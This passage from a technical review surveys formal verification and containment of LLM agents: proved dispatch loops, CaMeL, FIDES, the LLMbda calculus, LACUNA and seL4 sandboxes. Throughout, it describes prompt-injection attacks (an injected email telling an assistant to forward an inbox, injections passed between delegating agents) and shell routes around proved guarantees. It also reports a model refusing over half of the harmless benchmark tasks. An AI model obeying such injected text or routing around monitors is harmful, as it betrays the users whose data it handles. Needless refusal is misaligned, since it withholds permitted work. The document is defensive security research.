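Their claim that the barrier rules out tautological specifications "by construction" seems too strong. They argue that a property written without access to the code cannot carry information about it, but the property "true" carries no such information and is still a tautology. The barrier stops a model from copying the code, but preventing empty rules requires another safeguard. The experiment also gives little evidence about copying. When the template fitted the flow, the specifications written without the barrier contained a few traces of the code, such as line references in comments, but were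 not tautological. In the other flow, the barrier helped by forcing the model to use the template's fields, but one flow cannot show how often that would happen.

The same problem occurs in working agent software. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) proved that their pipeline never marks a step as done until an independent check has passed it. They then examined the checks in their own catalogue and found 47 that passed if the thing they were meant to inspect was missing. An agent could have satisfied one of these by deleting its work. One check was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the formats of known citations, so it never examined a fabricated case in an unfamiliar format. The theorem was true throughout, and all 47 checks had passed code review.

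Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired the checks, which then rejected all 209 of their deliberately damaged files. But when they damaged files in a new way, 23.3% passed. Moon and Varshney's gates may also have undetected weaknesses, since a test that inserts mistakes can only reveal weaknesses to the kinds of mistake it inserts.

A specification that isn't empty can still be too narrow. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a proof that a test program never crashes a software library, for any input up to 64 megabytes. The library still has a memory error that appears when a program reads twice from the same source, which the test program never does. The paper proposes a test program whose input determines the sequence of calls, so that one proof covers every legitimate use of the library. The havoc oracle does much the same for agents by allowing every sequence of actions, but it can only generate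 actions that are in the type.

### Narrow actions and the general shell

The usefulness of a proof therefore depends heavily on the choice of action type. Leaving an action out of the type gives the strongest protection against it. If no value of type Action represents deleting a file, the model cannot request a deletion through the loop, and the policy needs no rule about it.

Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". Suppose a developer adds a general shell tool to PocketFlow's allowed list, and the agent uses it to print a file outside the workspace. The loop emits a tool call, which the policy permits because the tool is on the list. It emits no read event, because the shell did the reading. Every path in read_paths still starts with the workspace folder, so the theorem remains true even though the agent has read a file that the policy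 was meant to protect.

The developer could include the command's text in the event and write a policy for it, but that brings back the Makefile problem, in which the same command does different things in different projects. Tether handles this by observing the command's effects. A proof about the dispatch loop cannot cover those effects, because the command runs after the loop has dispatched it.

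Offering safer tools alongside the shell does not solve the problem either. *SWE-MILE* (2026) describes a coding agent that has a shell and separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. The agent could still do all three through the shell, so the researchers had to analyse its commands to determine which files it had viewed. To get a strong guarantee, a developer would have to remove the shell or confine it in a sandbox whose limits replace the missing rules.

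This is a serious restriction for coding agents, which need to run compilers, tests and programs they have just written. Containment verification fits better where agents need only a few kinds of action, as in customer service or payments. Even there, each new kind of action adds cases to the proof.

### From the state machine to the running program

Moon and Varshney identify three ways a verified pipeline could still fail. Dafny would report a failed refinement proof, but not an effect that bypasses the modelled events or a policy that doesn't express what its author wanted. The trusted base contains the policy, the definitions that link the model to the specification, the parser and its connecting code, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and whatever ensures complete mediation.

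The theorem also describes a state machine, which is simpler than a running Python program and does not represent timing, hardware faults or concurrency (several operations happening at once). Moon and Varshney call this a standard limitation of formal verification and compare it with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose machine-checked proof excludes hardware faults. Excluding hardware faults is reasonable, but omitting concurrency matters more here because agent frameworks routinely run several tool calls in parallel.

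Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five of them let a developer require human approval before an action. In all five, a second action running in parallel could take effect while the first was waiting for approval, so a person who then rejected the request might be too late to stop the second action. The tests used fixed programs and no language model, so the fault lay in the frameworks' own control flow. A proof about a loop that handles one action at a time would not have revealed it.

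Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every outside effect must pass through. He verified a model of the gate's core with several tools, then compared the model with the deployed code on 12 million operations and found no differences. He calls this refinement evidence rather than a refinement proof, which is fair because testing can miss a rare ordering of events. Still, his model covers the approvals and cancellations that PocketFlow's model leaves out.

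*PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory. Its main theorems have been checked in Lean for arbitrary agent strategies, which resembles the havoc oracle. The paper similarly cautions that this check does not certify that the formal model matches a deployed pipeline.

### Proofs about workflows

Proofs about a pipeline's code can also cover matters other than outside effects. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved a limit on how many attempts a workflow can make. Each step v has a maximum number of attempts mᵥ, and a failed step can send work back to an earlier one, which restores the attempts already used. If the whole workflow allows at most R such repairs, then:

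total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × Σ mᵥ

A workflow with three steps, four attempts at each and two repairs will therefore stop after at most 36 attempts. The limit on repairs has to apply to the whole workflow, because if each step had its own limit, two steps could keep sending work back to each other forever. The result holds however the model behaves, but the rest of the software that runs the workflow has tests and no proofs.

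*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an agent's plan makes sense. The plan, or workflow, is a graph of steps with written instructions, such as finding a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. *Lean4Agent* represents the workflow in Lean and checks it in three layers.

The first layer checks structure, for example whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step could have written. The second uses a language model to derive a precondition and a postcondition for each step from the instructions, then checks that every precondition will hold when the workflow reaches that step. In one workflow, the step that checked a bug fix needed evidence from the previous step but was set to run without the conversation history, so it would not have received the full evidence. Lean identified the error before anyone ran the workflow.

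This second layer needs an assumption called LLMExec. For a step v in a context C:

C satisfies pre(v) ⇒ the model can carry out v and reach a context C′ that satisfies post(v)

Moon and Varshney treat the model as a havoc oracle, assuming nothing about it except the type of its output, and prove that certain effects cannot happen. Wang and colleagues instead prove that the steps fit together, on the assumption that the model can do each one properly. Their proof would not help against a model that follows an injected instruction, because such a model breaks that assumption.

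The third layer examines a recorded run to find where the assumption failed. Lean checks the conditions it can evaluate, Python programs check others, such as whether a web address works, and a language model judges those stated only in plain language. Not all of this layer's verdicts are therefore proofs.

Wang and colleagues generated 40 workflows with Claude Opus 4.6. On each of two benchmarks, they compared three workflows that passed the second layer with three that failed it. They ran the workflows with five models, including GPT-5.2.

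| Benchmark | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hard software problems from SWE-Bench-Verified | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points |
| 100 questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points |

Both differences are statistically significant, but with only three workflows in each group, they may partly reflect which workflows were chosen. The failing workflows still solved many problems, as expected, because a model can often make up for a gap in its instructions. Weaker models tended to gain more from the better software workflows.

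A language model wrote the preconditions and postconditions, so they could be wrong, as Moon and Varshney's specifications could. Wang and colleagues checked all 1,460 by hand for the experiment's 12 workflows and found 36 mistakes, or about 2.5%. All but two were conditions on variables that were too permissive, which makes a check easier to pass. Correcting the mistakes did not change any workflow's result.

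The team also used the diagnoses from recorded runs to rewrite workflows that had passed the second layer but still led to wrong answers. This solved a further 7.5% of the software problems on average, though part of that gain may come from having another attempt with test results to learn from. A comparison on 20 paper questions that the agents had first answered wrongly is more informative, because there were no test results and both methods rewrote the workflow. Rewriting with the diagnosis corrected about 22% of the answers, compared with 15% when a model rewrote the workflow without it.

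## Agent languages with built-in limits

A proof about a dispatch loop covers code that developers wrote in advance. When a model writes a new program for each task, there is no time to prove anything about the program before it runs. Developers can instead build the limits into the programming language, so that the interpreter or compiler restricts every program in the same way, even if the model that wrote it made a mistake or was manipulated.

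### CaMeL: planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the actions, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which the privileged model writes its choices as a program. Willison welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), after two and a half years of what he called "alarmingly little progress".

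Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their latest email and send the summary to a colleague, Ana. The email contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model sees only the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, it is:

```
email   = get_last_email()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this email", email)
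send_email(to="ana@example.com", body=summary)
```

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program as follows:

1. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable. The privileged model never sees the contents.
2. It passes the email to the quarantined model, which returns a summary. The injected instruction may distort the summary, but the quarantined model has no way to forward the inbox.
3. Before it sends anything, it checks the call against a policy. Each value has metadata, which CaMeL calls capabilities, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The summary inherits this metadata from the email.

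A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone without permission to read it. If Ana is not permitted to read the email, the interpreter can block the message or, as TechSpot explains, ask the user to confirm it.

The fixed program gives CaMeL control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as keeping the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of the plan runs. For example, if the program sends urgent emails to Ana and others to Ben, an attacker can write "urgent" in an email to have it sent to Ana, but cannot add a third recipient.

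Control-flow integrity doesn't protect the arguments of a call. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whatever address the email gives, the attacker could supply the address without changing the plan, and only the policy check could stop the message.

### What CaMeL costs

Zhao, Xu and colleagues' *LACUNA* (2026) reproduces CaMeL's original AgentDojo results for two models of the time. With o4-mini, CaMeL's task completion rate ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work, and one of 949 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL completed about half of the banking, office and Slack tasks but only 1.4% of the travel tasks, and no attack succeeded.

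Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, have since tested newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. This made little difference to how many tasks unprotected agents completed. They ran CaMeL without policies, so the results reflect only the fixed plans. The last column shows multi-CaMeL, their extension for groups of agents.

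| Model | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 1.5% | 0% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0% | 7.2% |

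Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, CaMeL reduced Fable 5's success rate from 91.1% to 84.4%. The two strongest models, both of which now have successors, handled the restrictions much better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success by 13 points and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded without it. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, and CaMeL's guarantee is more useful against adaptive attacks like those in *BrowseSafe++*, which often succeed against GPT-5.5.

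Policies can reduce task completion more than the fixed plans do. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. In this small sample, adding policies lowered the completion rate from 66.7% to 37.5% with one model and from 70.8% to 37.5% with the other.

Most of CaMeL's failures in the multi-agent tests came from having to plan before reading. CaMeL can only follow branches that its planner anticipated, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. In some tasks on industrial equipment, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for similar ones. The program that had called the agent was already written, so it used the wrong data.

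Controlling a computer through its screen is also a poor fit, because the planner has to anticipate what the screen might show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans average 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, but between 11.3 and 39.7 for computer use.

A plan with too many branches offers little protection. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In Garby and colleagues' tests without policies, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, and two attacks succeeded this way. The attacks didn't change the plan, but CaMeL's protection depends on the plan containing only the actions the task needs.

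CaMeL also assumes that whatever arrives as the user's request is trustworthy. This assumption fails when agents delegate to each other, because one agent can include text from an email in its request to the next. Every attack in the table that succeeded against CaMeL exploited this. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a hierarchy of two or more such agents cannot guarantee control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against it, though it completed fewer tasks.

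Developers who adopt CaMeL have to describe the structure of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process that output before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a small task, done once for each set of tools. Writing policies and labelling the data accurately take further work. The tool descriptions, labels, policies and interpreter remain in the trusted base.

### FIDES: hiding results from the planner

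*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary agent loop but hides untrusted results from the planner. In the email example, the planner calls the email tool and receives only a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0`. It passes this name to an isolated model, then passes the name of the resulting summary to the sending tool. Because the planner works one step at a time, FIDES can handle some tasks that depend on what an email contains. For example, the isolated model can answer yes or no to whether the email requests a meeting, and the planner can read that answer before choosing its next step. A policy has to permit the planner to read the answer, on the grounds that one bit of untrusted data is unlikely to carry an injection.

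No AgentDojo attack violated FIDES's policies when they were enforced. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of tasks in each of the four domains, compared with 70% to 99% for an unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues had to label the benchmark's data themselves, and they marked a field as untrusted if any of the attacks targeted it. Developers of a real deployment would have no list of attacks to consult when labeling each tool's output, and they would also need to write a policy for each tool. FIDES treats these labels and policies as trusted, along with the user's messages and the tool descriptions. It also blocks many tasks that require the agent to follow instructions in a file.

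### Noninterference in two runs

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents an agent from copying secret data to a public place. But an agent can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose a banking agent's program sends an outsider a greeting only if the user's balance exceeds $10,000. The greeting doesn't contain the balance, but an outsider who receives it can infer that the user has more than $10,000.

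Noninterference rules this out by requiring that two runs look the same to anyone who can see only the public outputs. Both runs start with the same request and public data, but the balance is $500 in one and $50,000 in the other. The greeting program violates this requirement because it sends an email in only one of them.

The same definition works for trustworthiness. If two runs differ only in the text of an untrusted email, every output labelled as trusted must be the same in both.

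A language model's output is random, so even two identical runs can differ. Garby and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of the possible outcomes. They also allow a secret to affect whether a program finishes, because ruling that out is usually too restrictive. In slightly simplified notation, their property is:

x ~ₘ y ⇒ Dₘ(x) ⌣ Dₘ(y)

Here x and y are starting states, each with a program and a conversation, and x ~ₘ y means that they look the same to an observer who can see only data up to label m. Dₘ(x) gives the probability of each outcome that this observer can distinguish. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or the interpreter may stop it. Two sets of probabilities are compatible, written ⌣, if increasing some of the probabilities can make the sets equal without either total exceeding 1.

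| Starting balance | Probability of replying "yes" | Probability of replying "no" | Probability of not finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $50,000, program A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $50,000, program B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

Suppose programs A and B both behave as in the first row when the balance is $500. Program A satisfies the property because raising its probability of "no" to 0.5 makes the two cases equal. Program B does not, because the probability of "yes" would have to be at least 0.7 and that of "no" at least 0.5, which add up to more than 1. When every run finishes, the property requires the probabilities to match exactly.

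Program A still reveals something, since a "no" means that the balance is $500. Garby and colleagues proved that the statistical distance between the two sets of outcomes, a standard measure of how well an observer can tell them apart, is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For program A, this limit on the leak is 0.25.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed a programming language, the LLMbda calculus, in which every program satisfies this property. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language made of functions, with operations to prompt a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model returns. Every value has a label that marks it as secret, untrusted, both or neither. The LLMbda interpreter updates these labels at each step of the program, whereas Tether infers its labels from system calls.

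The interpreter also labels the control flow. Once the banking program tests the balance, the interpreter treats everything in the branch that follows as secret, so a check in the email tool blocks the public greeting.

CaMeL's interpreter relies on each variable's label to reflect everything that influenced its value. Garby and colleagues found that a label can miss a secret condition that affected the value, because CaMeL updates labels only on the branch that runs. They also found that CaMeL retries failed programs from ordinary Python code outside the interpreter, where nothing tracks what each failure reveals. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the labelling problem, although it doesn't retry failed programs.

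To handle untaken branches, the LLMbda interpreter stops any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a secret branch. This blocks some harmless changes, because the interpreter has information from only one run. Retries must happen inside the language, where the labels still apply.

The proof uses a second, imaginary interpreter that skips any computation as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and returns an empty value instead. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the real outcome probabilities for two starting states that look the same to the observer, and let ω₀ and ω₁ be those from the skipping interpreter. The proof establishes:

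μ₀ ≤ ω₀ = ω₁ ≥ μ₁

The middle equality holds because the skipping interpreter never uses the data that differs. The inequalities hold because skipping a computation never makes a program less likely to finish. The ω probabilities also add up to at most 1, so μ₀ and μ₁ are compatible.

Lean has checked this proof for every program in the language, including programs that run code from the model, whatever that code contains. The interpreter is also written in Lean. Another theorem connects its results to the probabilities in the definition, assuming that the model's responses follow a fixed distribution for each conversation.

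### What the theorem allows a program to weaken

Strict noninterference would prevent the program in the email example from sending the summary, because the calculus's sample email tool requires a trusted subject and body and the summary comes from an untrusted email. To send it, the program has to use an operation called endorse, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. The endorsed summary may still contain whatever the attacker put in the email.

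Endorsing a value from a short list is safer. If the program needs only the email's category and accepts only eight fixed values, the attacker can influence at most three bits of the message.

The theorem still guarantees secrecy when a program uses `endorse`, because labels track secrecy and trustworthiness separately and `endorse` changes only trustworthiness. Whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses, secret data can influence public outputs only through whether the program finishes. The theorem would also cover an operation that declassifies secrets and leaves the guarantee about trust intact.

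Garby and colleagues used the language to build an agent called Randori. Its planner first writes and repairs a program in a simulated environment with only trusted data, then runs the finished program on the real data. The planner can include endorsements, but must choose them before reading anything untrusted.

With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with policies enabled. The comparison somewhat favors Randori, because Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies and can endorse untrusted data. Removing endorsement lowered Randori's success rate from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

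Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed the contents, so the theorem did not apply to that data. Much of Randori's resistance also comes from planning before reading. In about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs, the attack required an action that the plan for the user's task would never contain.

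To adopt the calculus, developers must rewrite the agent and its tools in a new language. Current models have not seen this language in training, and it lacks built-in error handling. Developers must also label every data source and put a check in every sensitive tool. The theorem would still hold if a check were missing, but the agent could then act on untrusted data. The proof does not cover the code that contacts the model, and the tests simulated the bank and its files inside the language. Garby and colleagues note that it would be better to model external tools and data as well.

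### LACUNA: checking permissions before the code runs

LACUNA uses an existing language, Scala, and checks the model's code before running it. Wherever a program needs a model, the developer writes a call such as `agent[Int]("count the overdue invoices")`. The model writes Scala code for the task, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it there. If the check fails, LACUNA sends the compiler's errors back to the model for another attempt.

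The compiler accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. Zhao and colleagues give the example of code that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program needs a number. A language that checks types only during execution could change the balance before it reached the error. LACUNA rejects the code before running any of it, so the balance stays at 100.

Ordinary types describe the form of data, but not what the code may do. For that, LACUNA uses capabilities in a different sense from CaMeL's metadata. A capability here is a value that permits a particular effect, such as reading files, and code cannot create one for itself. An experimental Scala feature called capture checking records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses:

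```
String -> String        uses no capabilities
String ->{io} String    uses the capability io
```

Suppose a developer gives the model's code the capability `io` inside one block of the program. The code can use `io` to read a file and return the text. It cannot return a function that would read more files later, because that function's type includes `io`, which the compiler does not allow outside the block.

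In the email example, the developer could let the summarising step read the inbox without giving it any way to send mail. An injected instruction might cause the model to write code that forwards the inbox, but that code would not compile. After this step, ordinary code could send the summary to Ana.

Capabilities can also hide a document from the model that plans the work. LACUNA can put the document's text in a container that accepts only functions without capabilities. A hosted model writes such a function without seeing the text, and the function can call a trusted local model to read it. The result stays in the container, and the compiler rejects any function that would send the text elsewhere.

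Unlike CaMeL, LACUNA lets the model read untrusted text and change its plan. This suits tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds, but an attacker can then influence any action that the available capabilities permit. The developer therefore has to choose the capabilities for each call carefully.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on AgentDojo, giving each agent only the capabilities its task required. Eight of 1,898 attacks succeeded across o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with one in CaMeL's original results for the same models. With o4-mini, LACUNA completed 55.5% of office tasks and CaMeL completed 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA completed 63.6% of travel tasks and CaMeL completed almost none.

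The restrictions also make ordinary work harder. LACUNA completed 76.0% of τ²-bench's customer-service tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while an agent that made ordinary tool calls completed 90.0%. This 14-point gap is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as "on par". The compiler rejected 22.4% of the code for shop tasks. On telecom tasks, it rejected 89% of a weaker model's code, so that model made little progress.

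LACUNA's guarantee depends on trusting the Scala compiler, the runtime, and the surrounding program. About 400 test cases behaved as expected, but unlike LLMbda, LACUNA has no machine-checked proof. Developers need to turn on Scala's safe mode, because otherwise the model's code could start external programs or use hidden parts of the software without holding a capability.

Existing Python agents would need rewriting in Scala or another language with similar checks. LACUNA is also a poor choice for tasks that need very fast responses, since each call waits for both a model and a compiler. It limits how deeply agent calls can nest, because the compiler cannot distinguish a long task from one that will never finish.

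## How the guarantees compare

Suppose a company wants its agent to read files only under the folder /work/report/. A sandbox, a monitor and a proved dispatch loop can each enforce a version of this rule, but the versions differ in which reads they cover and how much of the assurance comes from proof.

### One rule enforced four ways

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel blocks access to files outside the permitted folders. *Sandlock* enforces such rules through checks in the Linux kernel, without administrator rights or a container image. The checks apply to the pipeline and every program it starts, so they cover shell commands and bugs in the pipeline as well as ordinary tool calls. The permitted folders usually have to include more than the workspace, because the agent's program must also load its own libraries. Nobody has proved the Linux kernel correct, so confidence in the checks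 comes from code review, tests and years of use.

A monitor at tool dispatch checks the path in each call to a file-reading tool against the rule. If nobody has proved the monitor's code correct, the company has to rely on review and tests. Even if the monitor denies a few hundred forbidden paths in tests, an unusual path could still get past it. The monitor also doesn't check files that an approved shell command opens.

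LeanGuard's decision procedure is machine-checked, which removes the doubt about the monitor's logic. If the company wrote the rule in LeanGuard's policy language, LeanGuard would apply it correctly to every path, provided that the adapter supplied accurate facts. But if a path in the workspace pointed to a file outside it and the adapter didn't detect this, LeanGuard would allow the read.

Tether applies proved rules to shell commands too, although its translation of system calls into reads has only been tested, not proved. Sistla and colleagues suggest that a busier system could run a faster version of the monitor, written in a language such as Rust, and test it against the Lean version. That would weaken the evidence somewhat, because the proofs would no longer cover the program that makes the decisions.

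The proof for the PocketFlow loop covers every read that the loop records, but not files that a shell command or other Python code opens.

| Approach | What it covers | What it trusts | Evidence | If the pipeline's code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Every file that the pipeline and its child processes open | The kernel, the hardware and the sandbox's settings | Review, tests and experience | The rule still applies, but the new version may need other folders |
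| Unproved monitor | Read calls that reach the monitor | The monitor's code, its rules and the tools | Review and tests | The rule still applies if calls still reach the monitor; new tools need new rules |
| Monitor with a machine-checked decision procedure | The same calls, with decisions that match the written policy in every case | The policy, the adapter, the tools, and Lean's compiler and runtime | Proof for the decision, review and tests for the rest | The proof still holds; changed tools may need new rules and a new adapter |
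| Proved dispatch loop | Every read that the loop can emit, for every sequence of actions | The policy, the connecting code, Dafny and its compiler, and the absence of other routes to files | Proof for the loop's model, tests for the compiled program | Developers must run the proof again and may have to repair it |

### Is a sandbox's guarantee only empirical?

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by the scenarios they cover. If S(γ) is the set of adversarial scenarios covered by a guarantee γ, their ranking is:

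S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal)

An empirical guarantee covers tested inputs, a distributional one covers inputs from an assumed distribution, and a universal one covers every value of the action type. One paper rates sandboxing as empirical at most and its own method as universal. As evidence, it cites Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that could give an ordinary user full control of a machine and went undiscovered for nearly a decade, until 2026.

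The ranking combines how many cases a claim covers with what evidence supports it. The sandbox's file rule covers every attempt to open a file, whatever the model outputs, but the evidence for it is empirical, and Copy Fail is a good reason to doubt sandboxes that depend on Linux. The PocketFlow theorem also covers every case and has a proof, but the evidence that a deployed agent has no other way to read files is also empirical.

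The two methods also cover different scenarios, so neither is strictly stronger. A sandbox can limit the damage from a bug in the Python runtime, which the PocketFlow theorem doesn't cover. The loop can restrict which tools the agent calls and how many steps it takes, which an operating-system sandbox normally can't.

Moon and Varshney accept much of this. Their deployed guarantee needs complete mediation, so they recommend a sandbox beneath the loop to cover what the theorem leaves out, such as direct Python calls and kernel vulnerabilities. If the deployed agent relies on the sandbox to block other routes to a file, the evidence that it reads only its workspace is no stronger than the evidence that the sandbox works.

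Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, make this dependence an explicit part of their theorem. In their design, the agent attaches a machine-checkable proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock runs the call only if the proof shows that certain agreed constraints will hold throughout. The guarantee applies to every agent, including a malicious one, but it assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through calls that the Airlock runs. From this assumption they prove:

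Eᵅ(i, s, s′) ⇒ E•(i, s, s′)

The left side means that a tool with input i can take the system from state s to state s′ while agent α is running. The right side means that the same change could happen with none of the agent's processes running. Developers can therefore work out a tool's effects once, without considering which agent will use it. If the agent could alter files by another route while the tool was running, that analysis might be wrong.

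Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using a container or a lightweight virtual machine for the isolation, so their proof also depends on a sandbox. They add that isolation is sufficient but not strictly necessary, because an agent may keep direct access to something if the analysis covers everything it could do with that access. For instance, direct read access to the workspace would not break the company's rule.

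### Proved isolation

Isolation itself can be formally proved, as it has been for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In seL4, a program can reach an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is an unforgeable reference with rights to use the object. Proofs in the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant show that the kernel's C code follows its specification and that one component cannot change or learn another's data without authorization. For some configurations, the proofs extend to the machine code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

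This is a universal guarantee in Moon and Varshney's sense, and it is broader than theirs because it holds whatever code the isolated component runs. They cite seL4 when discussing the limits of verification, so it is odd that their ranking has no place for it. The label "empirical" fits most sandboxes that people use for agents today, but isolation can provide stronger guarantees.

According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since its developers completed the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found defects in unverified parts, such as boot code and support for several processor cores. The project is reporting on its own code, but the contrast is fairly persuasive.

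*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the proof about information flow alone took about 51 person-months and 27,756 lines of proof for 8,830 lines of C. Language models can now do some of this work, so a similar proof would probably take less human effort today.

Isolation backed by formal proofs is also used commercially. AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine separates customers' virtual machines on its Graviton5 servers, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe about 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs for it. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. The verification is not yet complete, and it assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly.

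Neither system would enforce the company's file rule by itself. The Nitro proofs are about separate virtual machines, so the company would have to keep its other files out of the agent's machine. On seL4, a separate component would have to serve the files. If that component held only the workspace, the kernel's proof would help keep the agent away from everything else, but if it also held other files, its own code would have to enforce the rule correctly.

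*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) ran agents on the seL4 kernel, with a separate capability for each function an agent could call. On AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, attacks succeeded in 48% of cases when the agent held every capability and 7% when it held only those its task needed. The kernel refused all 2,095 calls to functions for which the agent held no capability. In a harsher test, a script replaced the model and made every call the attacker needed. The kernel stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that worked without the restrictions. The other 67 used only functions that the user's task required, such as a payment function with the attacker as recipient.

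Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 68% to 58%, a drop that was not statistically significant on 37 tasks. Alhindi chose the capabilities from the benchmark's solutions. Someone who had to choose them in advance would probably grant more, and so stop fewer attacks.

The seL4 proofs do not apply to this prototype because it used a debug build on an emulated 64-bit Arm board, with an optional scheduler. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announces proofs of isolation for 64-bit Arm, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* does not list that processor with that scheduler. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.

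### Choosing where to put the proof

A wrapper's main advantage is that it works without the pipeline's source code. A company can run a vendor's closed-source agent in a sandbox, and the file rule will still apply after the vendor updates the agent. One wrapper can also serve many pipelines, so it may be a better target for proofs. Fifty-one person-months would be much easier to justify for a kernel that many systems share than for one company's agent.

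Updates still cause some trouble. A new version of the agent may need a folder that the sandbox blocks, and a monitor at tool dispatch needs rules for new tools. The wrapper's own code changes too. Verification still takes longer than development, so seL4 has fewer verified configurations than supported ones, and its users may have to choose between a new feature and a proof.

Verifying the pipeline's code can also reveal a developer's mistake before anyone runs the agent. If a programmer changed the loop so that it read a file before checking the path, Dafny would reject the new version. A sandbox would block the forbidden read at runtime, but the bug would remain and the user's task might fail. Like the proofs for LeanGuard and Tether, the proof about the loop covers every sequence of actions, however long. But it also includes the code that acts on each decision, whereas *Agenra* relies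 on unproved Python code to run exactly the call that its core approved.

Some wrappers also allow checks before deployment. Alhindi's design fixes every agent's capabilities before the system starts, so a program can analyse how a team of agents might behave. For a simulated accounts department, this analysis showed that text from an email could reach an agent that could change suppliers' bank details. In tests with a malicious email, the agent changed a supplier's account in 7 of 40 runs. Alhindi then replaced the agent that read the emails with a simple parser, and no account changed in another 40 runs.

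Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable, because it depends on deterministic code. This is true of the theorem but less clearly true of a deployed agent, since a more capable model may be better at finding a route around the loop or a flaw in the kernel. The same concern applies to a sandbox that engineers have only tested, and is a good reason to want proofs about the boundary as well as the loop.

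Vendors have started to advertise such proofs. Knight (2026) reports in *Why math proofs are becoming essential as AI attacks speed up* that Amazon claims AWS Greenlight can mathematically verify agents' behaviour, but a buyer would need to know which component the proofs cover.

### The assumptions they share

All four ways of enforcing the file rule need complete mediation. An operating-system sandbox has an advantage because a process normally has to go through the kernel to open a file. The sandbox can still miss a file that an outside service reads on the agent's behalf.

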